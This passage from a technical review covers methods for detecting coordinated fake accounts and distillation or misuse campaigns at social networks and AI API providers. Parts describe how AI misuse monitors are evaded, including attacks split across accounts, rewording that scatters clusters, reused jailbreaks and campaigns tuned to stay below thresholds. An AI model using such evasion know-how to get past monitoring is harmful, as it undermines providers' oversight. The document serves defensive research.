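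Pacheco and colleagues applied this to several kinds of evidence. They connected accounts that had posted the same images about protests in Hong Kong, retweeted the same messages about Syria's White Helmets or used hashtags in the same order. For suspected cryptocurrency manipulation, they compared when accounts posted.

The choice of evidence determines what the method can find, since accounts that share images may never post at the same time. It also determines which innocent people look suspicious. Activists may all post an image that their organisation sent them, and fans may retweet a singer within minutes. A stricter similarity threshold will not remove this benign coordination if the people really do behave alike. Pacheco and colleagues had no list of the true operators, so their case studies are better evidence that groups were coordinated than that one party controlled them.

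### Missed accounts and operators who adapt

A platform can estimate a method's precision by checking the accounts it flags, but counting the fakes the method misses is much harder. Tuenti estimated the number SybilRank missed by checking a random sample from its whole network, but confidentiality rules prevented Cao and colleagues from publishing it. Beutel and colleagues ran CopyCatch 20 times from different starting points. After the eleventh run, on average only 13% of the accounts it caught were new, so it had probably found most of the groups that fitted its definition. More runs would not find fakes that didn't fit the definition.

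Researchers can measure missed accounts more directly by creating fakes themselves. In one experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, Facebook's automated defences caught 20% of the fakes, and users had reported almost all of those. This result is compatible with the near-perfect precision in the SynchroTrap table, because a method can be right about nearly every account it flags and still miss most fakes.

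The field-test data from Tuenti in 2011, from RenRen and from CopyCatch all predate publication of the method being tested, so operators could not have read about it and adapted. SynchroTrap still found 201 campaigns of dishonest Page Likes three months after Beutel and colleagues presented CopyCatch. At least some operators had not adapted by then, perhaps because they didn't know Facebook's settings.

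Some "like farms", businesses that sell Likes, were already harder to catch. *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2015) describes farms that spread their Likes over longer periods and also like popular Pages. A related study, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms*, found that Facebook's detection algorithms did not work well against such farms. It examined what the accounts posted instead, and found that farm accounts re-shared other people's content more often than ordinary users did.

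### Fake accounts driven by language models

Content is now easier to disguise as well, because a language model can write a different post for each account. An operator no longer has to reuse text or pay people to write. Heeb and colleagues argue that generative AI has left graph structure as the most reliable sign of a fake account. They didn't measure this, and graph methods had failed to detect RenRen's fake accounts long before such models existed.

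The dating apps that Anthropic investigated in 2026 are more direct evidence about text, because no single exchange revealed the deception. It would also be harder to link accounts by wording if Claude gave each persona its own style. However, accounts that promote the same link or product still share a target, and language models don't extend a customer's deadline or supply new IP addresses.

Agents may also coordinate without an operator's schedule. Orlando, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network on which some agents ran an influence campaign (*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, 2025). Campaign agents that were told only which others shared their goal coordinated almost as much as those that discussed a plan and voted on it. Agents in more organised groups amplified one another's posts more in sync and told more similar stories, both patterns that coordination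 detectors look for.

The simulation therefore gives no reason to expect that language models will make every campaign harder to detect. It does make coordination weaker evidence that one operator controls the accounts. If agents coordinate once they know which others share their goal, agents belonging to several operators might do the same, and a detector could mistake their accounts for one operator's.

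## Building a graph from API records that contain no friendships

Tuenti and Facebook could study links their users had made, but an AI provider has to construct links by choosing a trait and joining the accounts that share it. Anthropic's February post on distillation mentions three such traits: shared payment methods, near-identical prompts and coordinated timing.

### Accounts that share a card, device or address

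The provider first links each account to every card, phone number, device and IP address it has used. It then draws an edge between any two accounts that share one of these. The edge is evidence that one operator controls both accounts only if strangers seldom share such an item.

*BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) used this method at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, where spammers ran millions of accounts from infected computers. On an average day, spam accounts outnumbered infected computers by about 50 to 1, so the accounts had to share IP addresses. The program linked accounts by the number of addresses they had in common. It counted all shared addresses on one organisation's network as one, because ordinary users of that network may share several by chance. It found more than 26 million spam accounts in two months, although a simpler check for sudden bursts of sign-ups could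 find over 20 million.

Using several IP addresses is not necessarily suspicious, since many people check their email on both a phone and a computer. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) calculated that a rule against webmail accounts with two or more IP addresses in a day would have a false positive for 77% of the accounts it flagged. *EvilCohort* instead looked for groups of accounts that used the same set of addresses, and found more than a million malicious accounts on five services over five months.

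The operator largely controls these edges because it decides whether to reuse a card or server. Honest customers who share an office's IP address can't choose whether it links them. Hong, Yu and Xie, in *Populated IP Addresses*, note that some heavily used addresses serve legitimate users while attackers abuse many others, and that commercial proxy lists do little to distinguish them. Devices can also create false edges. In data from the Chinese payment service Alipay, one group of accounts connected through shared devices and phone numbers contained 20 normal accounts and 7 malicious ones.

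### Accounts that send similar requests

An edge can also link two accounts that sent nearly identical text or requests with similar embeddings. The customer may not have written the prompt, so a graph built from whole requests would join everyone who uses the same coding agent with its standard instructions. Removing known templates first would help, but customers with the same task would still look alike, as the benchmarking customer and the distiller did in Khilar's experiments.

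Relays cause another error. Suppose a relay's account carries requests from two strangers, and each stranger also has a private account for the same project they send through the relay. The relay's account resembles both private accounts, so a program that follows edges would put the strangers in one group. A provider could avoid this by comparing conversations instead of whole accounts.

### Accounts active at related times

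Timing edges join accounts that are busy together or take turns. Liu, Chen and colleagues at Alipay used timing to remove doubtful edges from a graph of shared devices (*Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection*, 2018). They counted each account's actions in each hour of the day, multiplied two accounts' counts hour by hour, added the results, and cut the edge if the total was low. For example, two accounts that are each active ten times between 9 and 10 a.m., and at no other time, have a total of 100.

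This score would work badly for API traffic. Two unrelated programs that each send ten requests an hour, day and night, score 2,400. Dividing by traffic volume would not help, because the two programs have the same daily pattern.

The operator's dispatcher determines much of the timing of requests, but outside events also create timing edges. After an outage, thousands of customers' programs may retry at once, and many companies schedule jobs for midnight. A timing edge is useful only if requests coincide more often than such events explain. Even then, it may connect keys that belong to one legitimate company, as Khilar found.

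A provider can combine several kinds of evidence in one edge. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at the Chinese social network WeChat that compares pairs of new accounts for synchronised and abnormal registration details. Fake accounts form dense groups in the resulting graph, while real users have few links or none. The system flags about 400,000 of every million new accounts, with an average precision of over 96%. At 96% precision, about 16,000 of those flagged accounts would belong to real users.

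### Giving rare links more weight

A card that three accounts share is better evidence than an address that thousands share. A simple way to account for this is to give each shared item a weight:

weight = ln(*N* / *k*)

If *k* of *N* accounts share an item, the item's weight is ln(*N* / *k*). Among 100,000 accounts, an IP address that 5,000 of them share has a weight of ln(20), or about 3.0, and a card that three share has a weight of ln(33,333), or about 10.4. This simplified match weight from record linkage takes *k* / *N* as the chance that a random account has the item, and assumes that accounts with one controller always share it.

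Weighting alone doesn't stop common items from dominating the graph. Joining every pair of the 5,000 accounts that share the address creates about 12.5 million edges with a total weight of about 37 million, while the card creates three edges with a total weight of 31. The provider can ignore very common items, or it can make each item a node connected to the accounts that share it, in which case the address adds only 5,000 edges.

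Rarity is also an imperfect measure of shared control. Three flatmates on one home connection score the same 10.4 as three accounts on one card, although the card is much better evidence. The formula also gives low weight to attributes shared across the largest operators' accounts. In a set of 100,000 accounts, the fixed prompt that nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts sent would weigh only about 3.0, the same as the address in the example.

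### Attack edges without consent

Graph-based Sybil detection assumes that fake accounts struggle to make honest friends. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) proposes that platforms find out which users resist friend requests from fakes. On an API, nobody has to accept a link. The operator alone decides whether its accounts share anything with one another. It can also share an address with honest customers without their consent by renting servers from the same cloud company. Links between fake and honest accounts (attack edges) may therefore be absent or very common, and their number does not limit how many accounts an operator can run.

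The graph also lacks the well-connected network of honest users that SybilRank needs. Normal Hotmail users were mostly isolated or in small groups, usually of no more than 100 accounts. A programmer with her own payment card and internet connection would receive no trust and rank at the bottom, even though it is normal for an honest customer to have no links to other accounts.

Suspicion therefore has to rest on the presence of links. Zhao and colleagues explain why spam accounts form much larger groups than normal users. If each pair of *n* accounts shares an edge with probability *p*, an account has about *np* edges on average. When that average is below one, the largest group has on the order of log *n* members. When it is above one, a giant group forms that contains a substantial share of the accounts. Normal users fall far below this threshold, while accounts that reuse a limited set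 of addresses exceed it. An operator can also stay below it, but only by paying for more separate connections.

### Documents and cards as the scarce resource

That cost suggests another way to limit operators. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), by two employees of the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, argues that fraudsters cannot operate cheaply at large scale while collecting the money in many separate places. Accounts and proxies get cheaper in bulk, but bank cards and merchant accounts don't, because each one requires an identity check. Fraudsters therefore send many accounts' transactions through a few recipients, which the platform can look for.

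A distiller has no such recipient, because the provider sends answers directly to the accounts that requested them. The nearest substitute is something each account must present at sign-up, such as a verified document. If an operator can obtain *R* verified documents and the provider allows *c* accounts per document, the operator can open at most *cR* accounts. With 50 documents and three accounts each, the limit is 150. If each account made 850 exchanges a day, Alibaba's average at its peak, they would produce 127,500 a day in total, compared with Alibaba's nearly 3 million. But the provider must also cap each account's use, or the operator can send more requests through each one.

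Payment cards are a poor basis for this limit, since Alibaba's accounts used virtual cards and relays often run on stolen keys. Verified documents are harder to get in large numbers, if the checks work. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

Such a limit resembles Douceur's resource tests more than the theorems about attack edges. It restricts how many accounts an operator can open, but doesn't show which accounts have the same operator. He and Loh concede that their argument weakens where fraudsters can avoid identity checks, for example by cashing out through poorly regulated cryptocurrency services.

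### Seeds, dense blocks and past bans

Several graph methods remain useful because they don't need a connected honest region. One spreads suspicion from known bad accounts. Suppose a banned account used both the card and the address in the weighting example. A random walk from that account picks the card or the address with equal probability, then picks at random one of the accounts that used it. The walk has at least a 1/6 chance of reaching each of the other two card users, but a 1/10,000 chance of reaching an account that shares only the address. Rare items therefore count for more without a separate weight.

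*How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse*, from the payments company Stripe, recommends a similar search outward from each confirmed abuser. It suggests extra checks for an account with one weak link and a block for one with four strong links. Stripe's *Multi-account and account sharing abuse evaluation (v2)*, which documents a commercial scoring service, warns that scores based on an IP address are less accurate without device data. Stripe sells these tools and publishes no error rates in either document.

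Dense-block search needs no seed. Fraudar, for example, could look for a group of accounts with unusually many links to the same group of cards, servers and devices. In a test by He and Loh, 200 fake users and 200 fake products were planted in a real graph of Amazon reviews. Fraudar and the three other methods tested all failed when the fake users were linked to an average of only four fake products. With 8 or 16 links per user, Fraudar's precision was 78%. Dense-block search would similarly miss an operator whose accounts share few resources.

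He and Loh's own method reached 92% in the same test, but it also used a weak warning sign about each user. It looks for places where such signs accumulate. If *s* of the *t* accounts at one shared point show the sign, and a proportion *p* of all accounts do, the method calculates

*p̃* = (*s* + *Mp*) / (*t* + *M*)

*z* = (*p̃* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *t*)

*M*, the average number of accounts per shared point, lowers the scores of points with few accounts. Suppose that *p* is 5% and *M* is 50. If 600 of the 1,000 accounts behind a server show the sign, the server scores 76. If both accounts on a card show it, the card scores only 0.24. The score ranks suspicious points but is not a probability, because accounts at one point are rarely independent. He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40 because innocent traffic sometimes scored 20 to 30.

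At Grab, fraudsters took fictitious trips with colluding drivers and paid with promotional codes. About 16% of the passengers who used a promotion were fraudsters, compared with 91% of those who used one with a driver who scored at least 10. An AI provider could use the same method to count requests for written-out reasoning across all the accounts behind one server. The provider would still need to rule out that the server was a relay or belonged to a large employer.

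Before relying on a type of edge, the provider can use past bans to test it for homophily, the tendency of edges to join accounts with the same status. Suppose that 1,000 edges come from shared cards: 700 join two accounts in good standing, 260 join two banned accounts and 40 join one of each. Another 10,000 edges come from shared addresses, of which 9,400 join two accounts in good standing, 30 join two banned accounts and 570 join one of each. In both graphs, over 94% of edges join accounts with the same status, but the assortativity coefficient is about 0.90 for cards and 0.07 for addresses. On these figures, sharing a card with a banned account is useful evidence, while sharing an address with one is nearly useless. The test must leave out bans that the provider imposed because of a shared card.

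The Alipay data show how much the type of edge can matter. A method that scored accounts by the size of their connected group had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69. A neural network that learned a separate weight for each of six types of device identifier reached 0.92 to 0.94, although it also used about 200 demographic features. The largest weight was about 35 times the smallest. Before the test, Liu and colleagues removed accounts that shared no device with any other account, so the results don't show whether either method could detect an operator who keeps every account on a separate device.

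Past bans are also incomplete. In a second fraud at Grab, only 81 of the 466 users that the method flagged were on the police's list, an apparent precision of 17%. He and Loh checked 20 randomly chosen users from the other 385 about 15 months later and found that Grab had deactivated all 20. They estimate the true precision at 87% or more.

### A simulated AI provider

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated an AI service to study the effect of poor labels, because no public dataset of labelled abuse existed. The simulator chooses the type of attack and the type of operator, then gives the campaign a sophistication score *s* between 0 and 1. On average, a distillation campaign has 12 accounts and a shared pool of 5 IP addresses, 8 devices and 10 email domains. Accounts reuse the pool at a rate of 1 − *s*, so the most sophisticated campaigns leave few shared-resource edges in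 the graph.

The campaign then runs day by day. Its accounts at first behave like ordinary customers and later collect answers systematically. If the provider suspends some accounts, more sophisticated campaigns move the work to the remaining ones. The campaign ends when it has covered 80% of its subject area or lost 70% of its accounts.

Lee trained a detector based on decision trees to classify sessions (periods of use by one account) as innocent or as one of eight types of abuse. Its inputs include the number of requests, the gaps between them and each account's activity over the previous seven days. Four inputs measure links between accounts or simultaneous activity: how many accounts share the IP address, how many share the device, how quickly related accounts registered and how many sessions ran at once. Lee added random errors to many inputs to imitate imperfect measurement.

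Lee trained the detector on "operational" labels, which imitate a provider's everyday records, including delays, missed abusers and wrongly accused customers. The simulated provider identifies only 10% of distillation sessions, after a median delay of about 90 days. Lee then tested the detector against three sets of labels. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of sessions that are malicious. The last two columns use a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

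| Labels used in the test | Sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC | Malicious sessions found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Labels confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational labels | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the labels a provider would use to judge it. That is true in the simulation, where the true labels are known, but a real provider that measured 0.313 could not tell whether its detector was poor or only its labels were.

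Even against the true labels, about one flagged session in four was innocent, and that share would rise if abuse were rarer.

The simulation provides little evidence about how useful links between accounts are. The number of requests influenced the detector most, followed by how much of a subject area an account had covered. Registration speed and shared devices and addresses came next. Lee did not test the detector without these inputs or report its accuracy separately for sophisticated campaigns, which share the fewest devices and addresses.

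Lee also acknowledges that the simulation's own rules created some of the patterns the detector finds. For example, the rules make bot farms share devices, so a detector that learns to look for shared devices is not evidence that real operators share them. The simulated distillation campaigns use far fewer accounts than the thousands Anthropic reported, and each malicious account serves a single campaign, unlike an account in a relay's pool.

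Lee's split between training and test data may not keep campaigns apart, although Lee says it does. Each account is in only one set, but a campaign has several accounts, so some could be in the training set and others in the test set unless the split kept each campaign together. The detector might then recognise a campaign it had already seen. It also judges each session separately, and Lee leaves grouping accounts into campaigns to later work.

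## Experiments on linking AI accounts by what they ask

Two other studies from 2026 try to group accounts into campaigns, which Lee left to later work. They use the content of requests, which a provider still has even if an operator gives every account its own card, device and connection. But related requests are weaker evidence of a common controller than a shared card is.

### One user's history or everyone's traffic

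If all of an operator's requests come from one account, a provider can examine them together. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They used a language model to write biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong, then split the questions into parts that look harmless. Llama-3-70B had an AUC of 0.71 when it judged one prompt at a time. Its AUC for recognising harmful users was 0.86 when it read a list of up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts.

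Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a similar method in *Magnet*. For each user ID, their program keeps a checklist of the attack components obtained and raises an alarm when enough of the list is complete. Both methods require the provider to trace all of an attacker's requests to one user ID, so they fail if an operator uses a new account for each component.

A provider can also ignore accounts and test all recent traffic at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) do this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. They convert requests to embeddings, then compare a window of 1,500 recent requests with a reference set of ordinary ones:

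difference = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets contain the same mix of requests, the result is close to zero. The program sets the threshold by comparing samples of ordinary requests with one another. The test flagged 59.0% of windows in which 5% of the requests came from a distillation campaign and 93.7% of those in which 10% did. It also wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. Because the test flags whole windows, the provider still doesn't know which accounts to investigate.

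That false-alarm rate is probably too optimistic for real traffic, because the ordinary windows came from the same datasets as the reference set. When Khilar tried the test on real chat logs, in which popular subjects change from week to week, the test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, against a target of 1%. The reference set must also be free of campaign traffic. When Liu and colleagues made campaign requests 5% of the reference set, ordinary windows no longer resembled it, and the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%. Windows with the same 5% share of campaign requests looked normal, and the test caught only 0.3% of them.

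### Finding accounts that deviate together

Khilar's own monitor does try to identify accounts. It looks for a group whose requests differ from ordinary traffic in the same way.

The monitor first gives each account a topic fingerprint. It converts the account's requests to embeddings and, for each of 300 randomly chosen vectors ω, calculates

ρ(ω) = sum of e^(−iω·x) over the embeddings x of the account's requests

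The fingerprint is a list of sums. Each term in a sum is like an arrow of length one whose angle depends on the content of a request. Arrows from similar requests point the same way and add up to a long arrow, while arrows from requests about many different subjects mostly cancel out.

Some subjects are always popular, so the monitor compares each fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks:

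*y* = Σ^(−1/2) (ρ − *n*μ) / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of requests the account sent, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the fingerprints of single ordinary requests. If an account sent a random sample of last month's requests, *y* would contain only noise.

The monitor then subtracts the average *y* of all accounts, which removes changes that affect everyone, such as interest in a news event. Next, it compares every pair of accounts *a* and *b*:

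similarity = (*y*ₐ · *y*ᵦ) / (|*y*ₐ| |*y*ᵦ|)

The similarity is 1 if the two accounts deviate from normal traffic in exactly the same direction and about 0 if their deviations are unrelated. The monitor uses the table of similarities to calculate a weight for each account (its entry in the top eigenvector), which is highest for accounts in the most similar group. The candidate group is the smallest set of accounts that together carry half of the total weight.

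An earlier version did not divide by the sizes of the deviations, so someone who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the result. It also failed when colluding accounts mixed ordinary prompts with their campaign prompts. Suppose two colluders' deviations are (8, 0) and (6, 2), and mixing in ordinary prompts halves both, to (4, 0) and (3, 1). Their similarity falls from 48 to 12 without the division but stays at 0.95 with it. Mixing in ordinary prompts still makes a campaign harder to find, because real accounts also contain noise.

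Finally, the monitor gives the candidate group a high score if the group's requests concentrate on a broad subject but are not near-duplicates. Innocent groups that use scripts or templates often send near-duplicates.

Some group always scores highest, even in a week without a campaign. Khilar therefore scores the top group in past weeks and sets the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. Using whole past weeks is important because the common shortcut of building artificial weeks from randomly chosen accounts breaks up innocent groups, such as students with the same homework, and makes the threshold too low. A threshold also becomes outdated. One that Khilar set on early weeks and never updated raised an alarm in 12% of later tests without a campaign.

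### Results on weeks that the design had not used

Khilar tested the monitor on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and treated each disguised IP address as an account. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones. Each sent about 33 requests a week to match the volume of an ordinary account, for a total of about 1,640. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns.

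Khilar developed the method on one set of weeks, then fixed every setting and ran the method once on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often three versions raised an alarm. The first weights accounts partly by the size of their deviation, the second uses only the deviation's direction, and the third uses direction but scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one. For campaigns, an alarm counts only if the monitor raised no alarm on the same week without the campaign.

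| Traffic | Size and direction | Direction only | Direction, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of generated maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Innocent benchmark run, ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent benchmark run, three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

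The monitor was therefore good at catching a campaign that concentrated on one subject. But in the development weeks, the first version caught a campaign of generated instructions on many subjects only 1% of the time. A distiller that wants a broad range of abilities may be much harder to find than one that wants only mathematics.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only 17 weeks, and only two or three of those weeks had any false alarms. Khilar points out that testing many groups of accounts from the same week doesn't solve this. In the development weeks, one version had no false alarms in 960 tests, but those tests covered only 24 weeks, so the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

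An alarm also identifies only part of a campaign. In the development weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts that the first version identified were colluders, but it identified only 12 to 31% of all colluders. In a campaign of 50 accounts, it would identify between 6 and 15. Precision was high partly because colluders made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in these tests. In larger populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, the third version's precision was 73% in one test and 54% in another.

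The threshold is also based on the assumption that past weeks contained no campaign. When a campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, the second version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the third version's from 89% to zero. Keeping an old set of reference weeks limits this loss, but ordinary traffic becomes less like those weeks over time.

### Innocent groups set the limit

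Khilar designed the score to recognise generated training data, but later experiments contradicted the idea that it works this way. The first version caught campaigns of human-written maths questions 94% of the time and campaigns of generated ones 79% of the time. The score appears to detect any group focused on a subject that is unusual in ordinary traffic.

That explains why customers who benchmark a model with a standard set of test questions look like distillers. Benchmark runs triggered the first version in 79 to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as distillation did.

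Benign coordination also determines which campaigns the monitor can catch. Suppose the top innocent group scores above 3 in only one week in a hundred. The threshold is then 3, and the monitor misses a campaign that scores 2.5, however harmful it is. If a new school course adds a group that often scores 4, the threshold rises and the monitor also misses campaigns that score 3.5. In an experiment with simulated users, a single close group of ten innocent accounts hid campaigns that the monitor had always caught before. The innocent group's requests were about three to six times as concentrated as the campaign's.

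To measure benign coordination, Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in each week with the strongest pattern after shuffling requests among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that users were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The average was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. Because the ratio changed between periods, a provider would have to measure its own traffic repeatedly. WildChat is a poor substitute because it contains consumer chats, not API requests, and companies' scripts may well be more coordinated than people typing into a chat window.

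A provider could also look beyond the requests themselves. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Over 12 weeks, there are 4,094 possible schedules with at least one slow and one normal week. If the other accounts' activity follows the actual schedule more closely than it follows 99% of the alternatives, chance is an unlikely explanation. In simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group.

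Such a response would be much better evidence of shared control than similar questions are. But an innocent team that automatically switched to spare accounts also triggered the test in 82 to 98% of runs, so the test would not show that the accounts were breaking any rule. The test would also take nearly three months and slow down legitimate customers. Khilar estimates that about 16 to 42 innocent accounts would lose some service for each campaign detected.

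### Finding a few colluders among many accounts

Colluders would be much rarer at a large provider than in the main tests. Fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. Khilar found no version that had both an acceptable false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts would exceed 2.5% only on a service with fewer than 200,000 accounts.

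The campaign remained distinctive in these tests. When Khilar gave the monitor the true list of colluders, their score exceeded the threshold even in a population of 10,000 accounts. Without the list, the monitor picked the wrong accounts because other coordinated groups ranked higher.

The version that scores up to 20 groups helped with this. It found 93 to 100% of campaigns that had no ordinary prompts mixed in, but only when Khilar set the threshold using the test data, which a provider can't do. With a threshold set in advance, its false-alarm rate was about 5%.

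Dividing customers into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem. A provider with 100,000 accounts could run the monitor on 400 groups of 250, but if there were 50 colluders, a group would rarely contain more than one. Khilar ran 352 tests with one colluder per group, and every version failed in all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per group, the provider would also investigate about eight innocent groups a week.

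The monitor is more useful when other evidence has already linked some of the accounts. Khilar assumed that the provider knew 30% of a campaign, or 15 of its 50 accounts, and added the 50 accounts most similar to them. This recovered 96 to 100% of all the colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The known accounts indicate which of many coordinated groups to investigate.

These figures are also optimistic, because Khilar used the true size of the campaign to decide how many accounts to add. Only 35 colluders were left to find, so if all 50 added accounts were new, at least 15 were innocent. A provider could use the list to choose accounts to investigate, but banning everyone on it would be a mistake.

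### What undetected campaigns gained

Evading the monitor helps a distiller only if the answers it collects are still useful for training. Khilar tested this by training a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have obtained. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on 3,000 generated maths problems raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Among the campaigns that none of the three versions of the monitor caught, the most successful raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

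The undetected campaigns gained less because they needed requests that were both useful for teaching maths and similar to what real users ask. Khilar had a small language model rewrite maths problems to sound like users' messages, but only 7.9% of the results passed as real. A stronger model might do much better.

The 42% figure comes from one student model, one subject and two training runs, and the gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 of 400 test problems. The figure also applies only to teaching a skill that the student lacks. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was already better at maths, gained 9.8 points from just 100 maths prompts, apparently by learning how to present its answers. Mixing in ordinary prompts did not measurably reduce that gain.

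A relay avoids the shortage of suitable requests because its customers write the requests. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, but did prove that a campaign whose requests exactly match ordinary traffic cannot be reliably distinguished from it by content.

The weekly schedule is another weakness. By the end of its first week, the maths campaign had sent 1,640 requests, enough to raise the small model's score by about 8.8 points. That is twice what the best undetected campaign gained from 3,000 requests. An operator who can easily replace banned accounts may therefore gain more by collecting answers openly for a week than by hiding.

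### Clustering transcripts as they arrive

For cyberattacks, a weekly check would usually be too late. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a faster method in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They studied attacks in which agents on different accounts each complete one ordinary-looking part of a task. Their monitor processes each new request as follows:

1. A language model reads the transcript so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
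2. The monitor converts the transcript to an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster of transcripts. The transcript joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious transcripts, sorted by score and without duplicates.
4. If the new transcript is suspicious by itself, or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious transcripts together and decides whether to allow the request.

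Suppose the monitor adds up the three highest scores in a cluster and the threshold is 1.5. Three transcripts that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would trigger a joint review, even if none was suspicious enough to be reviewed alone. Comparing each request with cluster centres also takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents. The attacks were exercises from cybersecurity competitions, which the monitor had instructions to treat as forbidden. The table compares the clustering method with a monitor that used the same language model but judged each conversation separately. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

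| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Method | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate judgement | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate judgement | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage of clustering narrows as background traffic grows. In the larger stream, both methods caught fewer campaigns but also refused harmless conversations less often, so the table doesn't show how quickly the advantage narrows. A real provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each part of an attack, so its results could be worse than those at either traffic level.

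At a rate of 1.47%, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations would contain a refusal. Sun and colleagues tested an adaptation of the method with stricter limits on wrongful blocks. Neither it nor any of their other policies stopped attacks within those limits.

Clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier on average. At the higher traffic level, Brown and colleagues measured an average of 25.4 harmful steps before detection with clustering and 37.2 with separate judgement. Part of this difference arises because they counted a missed campaign as caught at its last step, and clustering missed fewer campaigns. It caught 85.0% of them, compared with 68.3% for separate judgement. The figures therefore don't mean that clustering would catch the same campaign 30% sooner.

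Even so, an earlier alarm can prevent more harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on single transcripts and found that monitors with an AUC as high as 0.95 for split-up tasks were still poor at flagging the harm at the right time.

The clustering method adds little delay for about 99% of requests, because the monitor only scores them and finds their cluster. The rest must wait while a language model reads several transcripts. These are mostly requests that look suspicious, so legitimate security researchers would probably have to wait more often than other customers.

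### Attackers who reuse their methods

Brown and colleagues also had six people try to defeat the monitor over two months. The testers could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts through 1,159 user IDs and found that rewording could scatter one attack across several clusters, which delayed the joint review. The researchers then changed the monitor to consider several related clusters at once. Because they made this change in response to the exercise, the exercise is weak evidence that the final monitor would resist new attackers.

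The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. The testers reused versions of the same jailbreak under different user IDs, and the monitor refused harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. As a single conversation grew longer, the refusal rate rose only early on.

This result depends on detecting repeated methods rather than recognising a person. Unrelated people may copy the same jailbreak from an online forum, and their transcripts could be grouped in one cluster. Yet the instructions for the joint review describe repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse. A class of students working on the same security exercise could also produce such a cluster. The harmless traffic in the experiment came mainly from ordinary coding and web tasks, so it provides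 little evidence about how often harmless work would be clustered this way.

Whether one person or fifty sent a set of related requests may not matter when a provider is deciding whether to refuse a harmful one, but it matters a great deal if the provider wants to ban every account in the cluster. Brown and colleagues measured how many campaigns the monitor interrupted and how many harmless conversations it refused, but not how often two accounts in a cluster had the same operator.

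## Experiments on linking AI accounts by when they send requests

A relay's customers write their own requests, so a monitor that reads content may find nothing that connects the relay's accounts. But the relay's software assigns each request to an account, and these assignments leave a pattern in the provider's logs. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar studied this pattern using only the times when each request arrived and when its answer finished.

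Facebook's CopyCatch and SynchroTrap were designed to detect accounts that act at the same times, but keys that share a small group of workers tend to be used in turn.

### Why shared workers make keys take turns

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that eight workers share 40 keys and each waits for an answer 80% of the time. On average, 6.4 requests are in progress, and the total stays close to that because a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another. Independent customers don't start requests in response to one another's pauses, so their total varies more.

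The occupancy ratio *R* measures the difference. If *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key *i* and *N* is the total for all the keys, then

*R* = variance of *N* / sum of the variances of *X*ᵢ over all keys

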